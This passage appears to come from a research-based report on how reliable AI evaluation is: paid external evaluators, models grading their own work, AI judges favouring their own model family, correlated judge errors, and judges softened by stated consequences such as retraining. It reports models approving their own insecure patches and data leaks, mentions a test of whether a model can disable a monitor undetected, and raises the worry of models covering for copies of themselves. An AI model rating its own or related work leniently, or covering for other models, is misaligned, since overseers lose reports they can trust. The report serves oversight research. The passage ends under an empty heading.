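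| Access to evidence | Three visits a year to take samples | The same | Whatever the company grants |
| Independent rechecks | None until the study's last months | A random 20% of readings | None among the accord's deadlines |
| Cost of an inaccurate report | Possible loss of license | Lower fees in the second year | Mainly lost reputation |
| Who receives the report | The state regulator | The state regulator | The company, and the public after any redactions |

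Some proposals would copy parts of the reform. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small. It would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Pooling would weaken the tie between an evaluator and any one company, but the evaluator would still depend on the industry if the companies ran the fund; in Gujarat, disinterested researchers ran the pool. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, which could avoid that dependence if the companies did not control it.

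Rechecks would be harder to copy in AI testing. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later, but Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and if their fee rewarded agreement, they might learn to give the answer they expected from each other.

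*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluator Apollo Research, offers a partial solution in which developers state specific safety claims and outsiders try to verify or disprove them. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model can switch off a particular monitor undetected, but would find it much harder to recheck a verdict that overall risk is low. The Forum's letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This could expose one lenient evaluator, but not a flawed method that they all use.

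It would also be hard to repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI companies, because it included 473 factories and the accord has only six signatories. There are only 20 ways to put three of the six companies under a new system and leave the other three under the old one. Even if all three in the new system got stricter reports than the others, that result would have a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck.

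A more practical experiment would vary the evaluators' incentives instead. Researchers could build a set of test models, some with hidden faults, and give the same set to many evaluators. They would tell a random half of the evaluators that the developer will choose who gets the next contract, and the other half that an independent body will. Counting how often each group approves faulty models and rejects sound ones would show whether dependence on the developer changes how readily evaluators approve models, makes them worse at telling faulty models from sound ones, or does neither.

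## AI models checking what they have just done

In everyday use, AI models often check their own work, while outside evaluators examine them only occasionally. A programmer may ask a coding agent whether the change it has just written is correct, or a company may have an email agent rate the risk of each action it takes. The model isn't paid to approve its work and doesn't lose free time by rejecting it, so if it is still lenient, the cause may be something other than personal gain.

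Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model rates an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which sells agents that review their own code.

### The same work in a different place

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's messages and the model's replies, each of which is called a turn. The model reads the whole conversation, including its own earlier turns, before it replies. Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three formats.

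| Format | Where the work appears | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | In the user's message, usually with no author named | A rating |
| Same turn | In the model's reply, just before the rating | The work and a rating together |
| Next turn | In the model's previous reply | A rating of that reply |

A model shows *self-attribution bias* when it rates its own work more favorably in the turn in which it did the work, or in the next turn, than it rates the same work in a new conversation.

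The researchers also varied where the work came from. In some tests, the model rated output it had just produced. In others, it rated a fixed example, such as another model's patch (a proposed code change), which the researchers had inserted into the conversation as if the model had written it.

When a model rates one of its own patches in two formats, such as in the conversation where it wrote the patch and in a new one, neither the patch's quality nor errors the model makes as both author and reviewer can explain a difference between the ratings. If GPT-5 doesn't know that a function fails on an empty file, it won't know this in a new conversation either. This comparison is hard to make in studies of people, because a welder can't forget having made a weld before inspecting it.

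### Ratings of working and broken code

The study covers models released in 2024 and 2025 by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. (The researchers say there are ten but list eleven.) For the main test, they chose real bug reports from open-source projects that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that broken patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

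They give AUROC figures for patches written by GPT-5.

| Judge | How GPT-5's patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | In the same turn | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | In the previous turn | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | As Claude's own work, in the same or the previous turn | 0.99 |

Khullar and colleagues use the figure 0.99 in two different comparisons. In one passage, it is GPT-5's score for rating its own patches in a new conversation, so only the format differs. In another, it is Claude Sonnet 4's score for rating GPT-5's patches. The judge also differs there, and Claude might do better partly because it doesn't share GPT-5's mistakes. The researchers also say they don't present same-turn results for work by other models, so it is unclear how they obtained Claude's same-turn figure.

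If the first comparison is right, GPT-5 was worse at telling working patches from broken ones when it rated a patch in the same turn that produced it. Given one of each, it would rate the broken one higher about 11% of the time, compared with 1% in a new conversation. If only its threshold for approving patches had shifted, its AUROC would have stayed at 0.99.

AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. An equal push toward approval could cause this even if the model isn't especially protective of its bad work, since a working patch that already scores 9 out of 10 can gain only one point, while a broken one that scores 3 can gain seven. Either way, the ratings then contain less information about which patches work.

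### Ratings of unsafe actions

In a second coding test, the researchers planted misleading instructions in the files a model had to work on. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions and written insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Because every patch was insecure, the test can't show whether the models had become worse at spotting insecure code or more willing to approve any code.

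In a simulated company where an AI agent with access to email could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the same leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was its own action. Across the computer-use tests, reversals in the other direction, with the higher risk rating given to a model's own action, were five to ten times less common.

An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after researchers forced them to click it. According to a draft, *Language Models Aren't Safe*, the average harmfulness rating fell from 82 to 61 on a 100-point scale, a drop of about 20 points but about a quarter of the original rating. The models had not chosen these actions, so the bias can also occur with fixed examples.

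Results for fixed essays about ethical dilemmas were mixed. Khullar and colleagues write that models more often became lenient than harsh when an essay was presented as their own. But in their ranking of ten models by average change, seven became harsher.

### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

The researchers also showed models the same insecure patches in a new conversation, varying only whether the prompt attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. This usually changed a model's average rating by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Placing the patch in the model's own turn changed the rating much more.

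A likely reason is that the label only adds a sentence to the prompt, whereas the model's own turn is part of the text it has to continue. Models learn from conversations in which a reply usually fits what came before, and "the code I just gave you is dangerous" is an unusual way to follow a confident answer. But the patch's position can't be the whole explanation, because in the coding tests the bias was often much weaker or absent when another model's patch was in the same position. Khullar and colleagues therefore suspect that models somehow recognize their own output.

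Newer models do rate work somewhat higher when it is labelled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, select plot and character ideas for a story and then rate selections of this kind on seven-point scales. The same selection scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made it, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten models.

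The conflict is smaller than it seems. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues' task also had no right answer, so a label could influence the judgment more, just as motivated reasoning in people is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous.

Anthropic ran a similar test for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. The company uses Claude models to grade other Claude models, so it benefits from showing that they are impartial. Each grader scored records of an agent's actions after being told that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the records attributed to Claude, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so by less than 0.2 points out of 10. All the records came from a different, weaker model, and only the attribution varied. The test therefore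 can't rule out a larger bias when a model rates what it has just done.

### Why fixed examples make a judge look reliable

Developers usually test an AI judge on a fixed set of examples because they can label these once and reuse them. Most of the examples come from people or other models, so the test will miss the bias if it appears mainly when a model rates output it has just produced.

Suppose a developer tests a judge on other models' patches, measures an AUROC of 0.99 and sets a cut-off that rejects 10% of working patches. If the ratings of working and broken patches follow bell curves of equal width, the judge should miss about 2% of the broken ones. The developer then has the judge rate its own patches in the same turn, where its AUROC is 0.89. If the ratings of working patches stay where they were, the judge now misses about a third of the broken ones. Repeating the original test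 would not reveal this.

Comparing models by their self-checks is also risky. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), 12 models estimated how often their own inferences about a user went beyond the evidence, and an outside AI judge made the same estimate. Models that reported more of these inferences tended to have fewer according to the judge. Qwen3-8B estimated its own rate at 13%, the lowest of the 12, while the judge estimated it at 49%, the highest. The correlation is uncertain because there were only 12 models, some of them related. The study also didn't vary who appeared to be the author, so the models may have had different thresholds for calling an inference unsupported.

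### Errors that models correct only for other people

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct an error without being asked to. It puts the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and then lets the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which the model's success rate is lower when the mistake is in its own reply. A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the mistake is in the user's message and 21% when it is in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 21/60, or 65%.

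Across 14 open-source models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the average was 64.5%. These models often had the knowledge to correct the mistake but didn't use it. The effect was large even though the planted mistakes were not really the models' own. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, often found little bias with other models' code.

The difference may come from what the models had to do. A user's wrong statement calls for a reply, but a model can stop when it reaches the end of its own wrong answer. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, so their models couldn't stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of having written the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

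Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, which suggests these models often failed to start checking. Tsui traces this to their training examples, most of which contain polished answers and almost no corrections. Training one small model further on 5,306 examples of step-by-step reasoning, which often included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had little or no blind spot. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model impartial when it rates finished work. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating its insecure code and found no consistent effect. The extra reasoning starts from the same conversation, so it may elaborate on a favorable first impression without testing it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) likewise found that more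 reasoning did not reliably change any of six cognitive biases in seven models.

### Gain or commitment

The models in these experiments gained nothing by approving their own work, since a high rating earned no reward and saved no effort. Training may still have given them a habit of approving it. If people preferred confident answers to ones that admitted mistakes, training would have rewarded models for standing by what they had written. Because that reward came during training, a fine for missed defects, which might restrain a paid inspector, would give the model nothing to weigh when it rates its work.

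Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to human commitment, in which people defend a choice because they made it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 model which of two latitudes was right for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had hidden it. It never changed an answer it could see unless the advice contradicted that answer.

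But the models in that study also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A stubborn person might dismiss such advice, so the models' behavior only partly resembles human commitment. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* also tested escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing plan because they have already invested in it. All seven models leaned slightly the opposite way, though the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

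A simpler possibility is that models tend to continue in the direction of their earlier replies. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that placing a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question, on which it had no earlier position to defend. Such a tendency could make a model more likely to approve a patch it has just written, even if the model has nothing resembling a wish to be right.

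Some AI safety researchers worry that a model might deliberately cover for copies of itself. Khullar and colleagues found that models they consider very unlikely to be scheming also rated their own work leniently. A lenient rating is therefore weak evidence of scheming, and ruling out scheming does not make the rating reliable.

### Moving the work to a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues consider the problem fairly easy to avoid by copying the action and its record into a new conversation before asking for a rating. The Claude Code team's second agent works this way, reviewing a change without seeing the conversation that produced it. A follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation, because the computer can reuse its processing of the earlier text.

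*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this remedy with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 combines the other two measures in the table into one score.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
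| Again in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The new session clearly did better than a second review in the old session, but its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be due to chance. That lead would have been statistically significant if Song had not excluded one single-review run, after finding most of its recorded text inside the script that wrote the result files. Language may also have affected the scores, because the reviews in the old session were in Korean and those in the new sessions were in English.

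Song's experiment may understate how much a new session helps with a model's own mistakes, because the errors were planted. But when Tsui took real errors that models had failed to correct and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation looks far better, but GPT-5 is stronger than most of the models Tsui tested, and a model can suspect that a patch is broken without being able to fix it.

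A reviewer in a new conversation may also lack information it needs. If a user told an agent to delete a folder, a reviewer that sees only the deletion may reject it. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this by showing its classifier the user's messages as well as the agent's commands. Moving the work to a new conversation also doesn't help with errors that the agent and reviewer share, or with any preference a model has for text that resembles its own.

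Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short interactions. Agents now work for hours, and software may replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. Doing so could weaken the bias by removing the model's original output, or strengthen it if the summary describes the work as finished and correct. The later studies of labels, earlier answers and new sessions each test part of the problem, but none repeats the main comparison, in which a model rates a patch it has just written both in the original conversation and in a new one.

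A company could run that comparison on its current models by asking them to rate a sample of their finished patches, both in the original conversation and in a new one, and checking the ratings against the project's tests. If the models rated broken patches higher in the original conversation, the company would know that their self-checks were too lenient. If the ratings were too high by the same amount in both, a new conversation would not help, and the company would need a different reviewer or better tests.

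## AI judges scoring their own model family

Developers often use one AI model to score, approve or reject the output of another. If both models come from the same developer and model line, the judge may favor the other model's work. Moving the work to a new conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but the judge and the author still belong to the same model family. A judge shows *self-preference* when it scores its own model's output higher than the quality warrants, which can happen even if the judge isn't told who wrote it.

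### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied three models that judged news summaries. They found that the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models might therefore favor some text because they can tell it is theirs. However, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

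Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that AI judges favor their own text because it is familiar. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The *perplexity* of a text is 1 divided by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to its tokens, so less predictable text has higher perplexity. If every token had a probability of 1/4, for example, the perplexity would be 4. Models mostly write tokens to which they give a high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, regardless of who had written it.

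A judge model may favor its own output because it recognizes the text as its own or because the text is familiar. If familiarity is the cause, the judge will probably also favor other models from the same developer, because related models tend to write alike. A judge that favors only text it recognizes as its own has no reason to favor those models. Either bias could occur without the judge gaining anything from its verdict.

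### When the judge's own answer is better

A model that solves 90% of a set of math problems should usually prefer its own answers to those of a model that solves 60%. A researcher who only counts how often judges pick their own answers can therefore mistake good judgment for bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used math, programming and multiple-choice questions whose answers can be checked. According to Żatuchin, they found that when strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly right.

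An AI judge that votes for its own worse answers may not be favoring itself. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 60 of them. It votes for itself on 54 of those 60, and on 16 of the 40 where its answer is worse, so it votes for itself 70 times in total, 10 more than it should. But those 40 questions are probably hard for it, and it might have chosen the worse answer on 16 of them even if another model had written that answer.

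Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, its votes for its own answer reflect confusion rather than self-preference. The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of their results lost statistical significance.

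The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. A panel of three unrelated AI models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Extra votes compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
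| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge voted for worse answers half the time regardless of who wrote them, so it was probably guessing. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but in over half the cases where it voted for its own worse answer, it no longer did so when another model's answer took that answer's place. A judge can therefore be more accurate overall and still be more biased toward its own work.

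Comparing a judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer can't show why the judge prefers its own. A judge that answered 42 to a math problem will presumably also grade 42 as correct, and so prefer it to another model's 37. The judge may only be repeating its mistake rather than favoring its own work.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers of roughly equal quality and compared how often a judge picked its own answer with a baseline drawn from answers by other models. According to Żatuchin, 8 of the 20 judges favored their own answers and 9 disfavored them. This is evidence against a universal bias, but the pairs may not have been closely matched. Two AI models scored each answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.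 The two scorers differed by more than that on about half of the answers.

Researchers can also hold quality constant by comparing how several judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, answer 620 medical questions submitted by doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, judges placed their own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this preference. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect.

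The other judges always included one model from the same developer. If that model was lenient too, 1.22 positions is an underestimate. But the comparison doesn't show which judges were right about the medicine. A judge may rank its own answer highly because it agrees with the advice, and the advice may be good.

### Judges from the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges also favor other models from their own family. It used four families of open-weight models, and no judge scored its own output. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, seeing the two responses in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. If a judge's choice changed with the order, each response got half a vote.

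Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing how much support the same family got from different judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading, because it makes a judge from a strong family look biased and hides the bias of a judge from a weak one. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows this second measure.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference | Judge's support for its own family minus its support for others |
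|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | 0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 6 points |

Qwen's and Yi's judges gave their own families the same boost, although the misleading measure makes Qwen's look very biased and Yi's look impartial. All four boosts were statistically significant. Adjusting for response length and human reviewers' verdicts didn't reduce the effect, although the reviewers often disagreed with each other.

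The results also support the familiarity explanation. Responses from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for responses from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each response was, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, since something else could make a response both predictable and appealing to the judge. The judges were also older models and not very reliable, picking a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order of the responses changed.

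Newer judges have shown similar leniency on safety. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Handshake AI study, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge responses to requests that could put children at risk. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed, the odds of rejection were about 30% lower when the judge and the author came from the same family. A response with a 30% chance of rejection by an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance with a judge from the same family. Every same-family pair in this analysis was a model judging its own responses, so the result is evidence of self-preference and doesn't show how the judges would treat other models in their family.

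The harm from this leniency depends on how the developer uses the judge. If Claude judges only Claude's responses and is equally lenient toward all of them, a stricter cut-off can correct for it. If Claude ranks models from several companies, one cut-off can't correct the ranking, because the judge is more lenient toward some models than others. In CAREBench, the Claude judge carries 70% of the weight in the final score, and Claude models had the lowest failure rates. When the researchers removed that judge, the ranking stayed much the same, so self-preference doesn't explain the overall result.

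The effect can also be tiny. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had three AI judges score how well an English sentence kept its meaning after a model translated it into another language and back. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave models from their own developer an extra 0.025 points and their own output an extra 0.035. Most of the effect came from Google's judge. The researchers work for RWS TrainAI, and their benchmark depends on these judges being fair. But the task left little room for subjective scoring, because the judges were given the original sentence and usually a description of the meaning that had to survive.

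*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) also found that the bias depends on what the judge is asked to assess. The study compared AI judges' verdicts with those of human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. (The annotators came from Toloka AI, an annotation company that employs one of the researchers.) In nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with its own or a related model, the judge favored the related responses by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for how natural the text sounded, but only 1.7 for safety. However, the annotators called 95% of the safety comparisons ties, so there were few real differences for a biased judge to get wrong.

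An AI judge doesn't always favor models from its own developer. GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10 points but was 7 points harsher than expected on GPT-4's. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own responses.

Two medical studies also disagree. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* that four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than unrelated judges did. Ratings were also more favorable in five of six comparisons between related models. Żatuchin reports increases of 6.6 points for related GPT models and 11.5 for related Gemma models, but cites the study under another title, so these figures may come from a different version. *MedProbeBench* (2026) found no such pattern when GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored medical guidelines. On one measure, GPT-4.1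 gave GPT-5.2 0.736, slightly below the 0.741 and 0.739 from the other two judges.

Models from different developers can also be related through training. A company might train a small model on text written by a larger one and then use the larger one as the judge. The small model has learned to write like its judge, so its scores may rise more than its quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), named after this problem, found that judges favored models related to them through training or family. A company that doesn't know which model wrote its training data can therefore have this problem even if it chooses a judge from another developer.

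### A shared taste for AI writing

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a broader preference for AI-written text. They had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by an AI model. All five usually chose the AI's description. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time.

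The same five models had written the AI descriptions, so Żatuchin could test whether each model favored its own writing more than the others did. After adjustment for how often all five chose each model's writing and how often each chose AI writing in general, models picked their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point preference but could easily have missed one of 3 points or less.

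Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that it matters to that business whether models share one taste. If they do, a brand can write for all of them at once. The counts behind the analysis are public, so others can check it. All five models in the analysis date from 2024 or earlier.

This result is hard to reconcile with the average boost of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found, unless the effect depends on the task. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, all descriptions of an item were based on the same facts. Answers to open questions can differ in substance, so a judge may prefer its own answer because it agrees with the content. Żatuchin makes a similar point about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. The same analysis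 found a preference of 14.8 points for a model's own passages, but these passages also restated what the model already believed.

Style also seems to matter. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style. The remaining half to two-thirds could come from agreement about the content.

When AI work is compared with human work, a judge from another model family may also favor AI writing. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. This could reflect a preference for their own output or for AI writing in general. Distinguishing between the two would require each model to also judge the other models' output against the same human work.

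### Mistakes that two reviewers share

Two reviewers can be completely impartial and still miss the same defect. Suppose each misses a share m of the defects, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% get past both, three times as many. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

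A worse reviewer can therefore be the better choice for a second review. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second misses 60% of the defects that got past the first, leaving 12% of all defects. An independent reviewer who misses 40% of all defects would also miss 40% of these, leaving 8%.

Mikhailov and colleagues measured how often AI judges make mistakes together. Their five best judges were wrong on about 38% of comparisons on average. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. If all five had the same error rate, the correlation between two judges' errors would be (0.69 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.5. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons, but if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on less than 1%.

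Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. One annotator labelled each comparison and another person reviewed the label. When the label was wrong, every judge that answered correctly would appear to make the same mistake. In 57% of the unanimous errors, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. These disagreements may come from AI judges' reluctance to call a tie, in which case they are weak evidence about whether the judges would miss the same bug.

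Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Nine judges, two effective votes* (Kohli, 2026) studies this problem. If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ, averaging n judges reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine judges reduce it only as much as 1.8 independent judges would. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 on a measure of agreement with people, slightly below the 49.4 of the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

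Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 responses. A hospital that polled only the AI judges could mistake their shared leniency for confirmation that the responses were acceptable.

Shared errors can also look like favoritism. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favor models that behave like them. If two models make the same error, one will approve the other's answer by mistaking it for a correct one.

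### Choosing a judge from another family

Using an unrelated judge removes the reason for same-family leniency but may not reduce shared errors much. In PRIMEAPE, judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than unrelated judges did (0.30 against 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). One pair of closely related Llama models was an exception, at 0.64. Nearly identical models are therefore a poor choice for a pair of reviewers, but models from different companies may not be much more independent than less similar models from the same company.

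The choice of judges can change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel drawn equally from four model families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two models being compared. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those differences probably came from instability in the judges' verdicts. A balanced panel would avoid giving one family an extra vote, but it can't correct a preference that all the judges share.

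Changing the judges' instructions can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues cut it by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. That fits the smaller effects in M-GATE, where the judges answered a specific question. Tests that run the code are better still for faults they can detect, because their results don't depend on whether the code looks familiar.

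How much an unrelated reviewer would improve code review is less clear. Awuni and colleagues did not test code, and most of the other studies measured preferences between answers rather than the ability to find bugs. In Khullar and colleagues' test, GPT-5 may have rated its own patches in a new conversation as accurately as Claude Sonnet 4 rated them. If so, switching to Claude would not have helped.

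The Claude Code team's review agents check code written mostly by Claude. The most useful comparison for the team would have Claude and a GPT model review the same set of bugs, some made by Claude and some by GPT in real work, with the same instructions, tests and computing budget. Suppose Claude misses 30% of its own bugs and 20% of GPT's, while GPT misses 20% of Claude's and 30% of its own. The reviewers are equally good overall, but each catches more of the other's bugs, so having GPT review Claude's code would reduce missed bugs by a third. If Claude instead misses 20% of both models' bugs and GPT misses 30% of both, replacing Claude with GPT would make the review worse.

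A team that can afford both reviewers should also count the bugs both miss. In the second case, GPT is the weaker reviewer on every kind of code, but it would still be worth adding if it caught many of the bugs Claude let through. Planted bugs would make this test easier but could make the results misleading, because the person or model that planted them might not make the same mistakes as Claude.

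## AI judges whose verdicts have consequences

The models in the studies of self-checks and same-family judges gained nothing by approving work. In practice, a company may retrain or shelve a model because an AI judge failed it, and training often uses a judge's scores as the reward. A judge could gain from approving work through a consequence stated in its prompt, which matters only if the judge has learned to respond to such statements. It could also gain through a reward in training, where software assigns each output a number and adjusts the model to make outputs with higher numbers more likely. Rewarding approvals in this way can make a judge more lenient whether or not the model wants anything.

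### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated consequences change AI judges' verdicts, using 1,520 fixed responses. The prompts came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two sets of requests that invite harmful answers, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. Each set had equal numbers of safe answers, borderline answers, refusals and overtly harmful answers. Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning.

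The researchers varied only the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The baseline prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three each added one consequence. In one, models with consistently low scores would be retrained; in another, they would be permanently removed from service; and in the third, models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users. With three judges and four prompts, the design called for 18,240 verdicts. The table shows how often the judges labelled borderline answers unsafe.

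| Benchmark and judge | Baseline | Retraining | Removal | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

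The largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, means DeepSeek-R1 missed about 15 more of the 150 borderline answers. Some changes look like a threshold shift. When Qwen read about retraining, it also labelled fewer of HarmBench's safe answers unsafe (7.3%, down from 10%), so d′ stayed at about 1.0 while c rose from 0.78 to 0.95. In DeepSeek-R1's largest fall, d′ dropped from 0.88 to 0.67, but with 150 answers of each type, that drop could be due to chance. These figures also assume that every borderline answer deserved to fail, although the researchers designed those answers to be debatable.

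### How strong the evidence of leniency is

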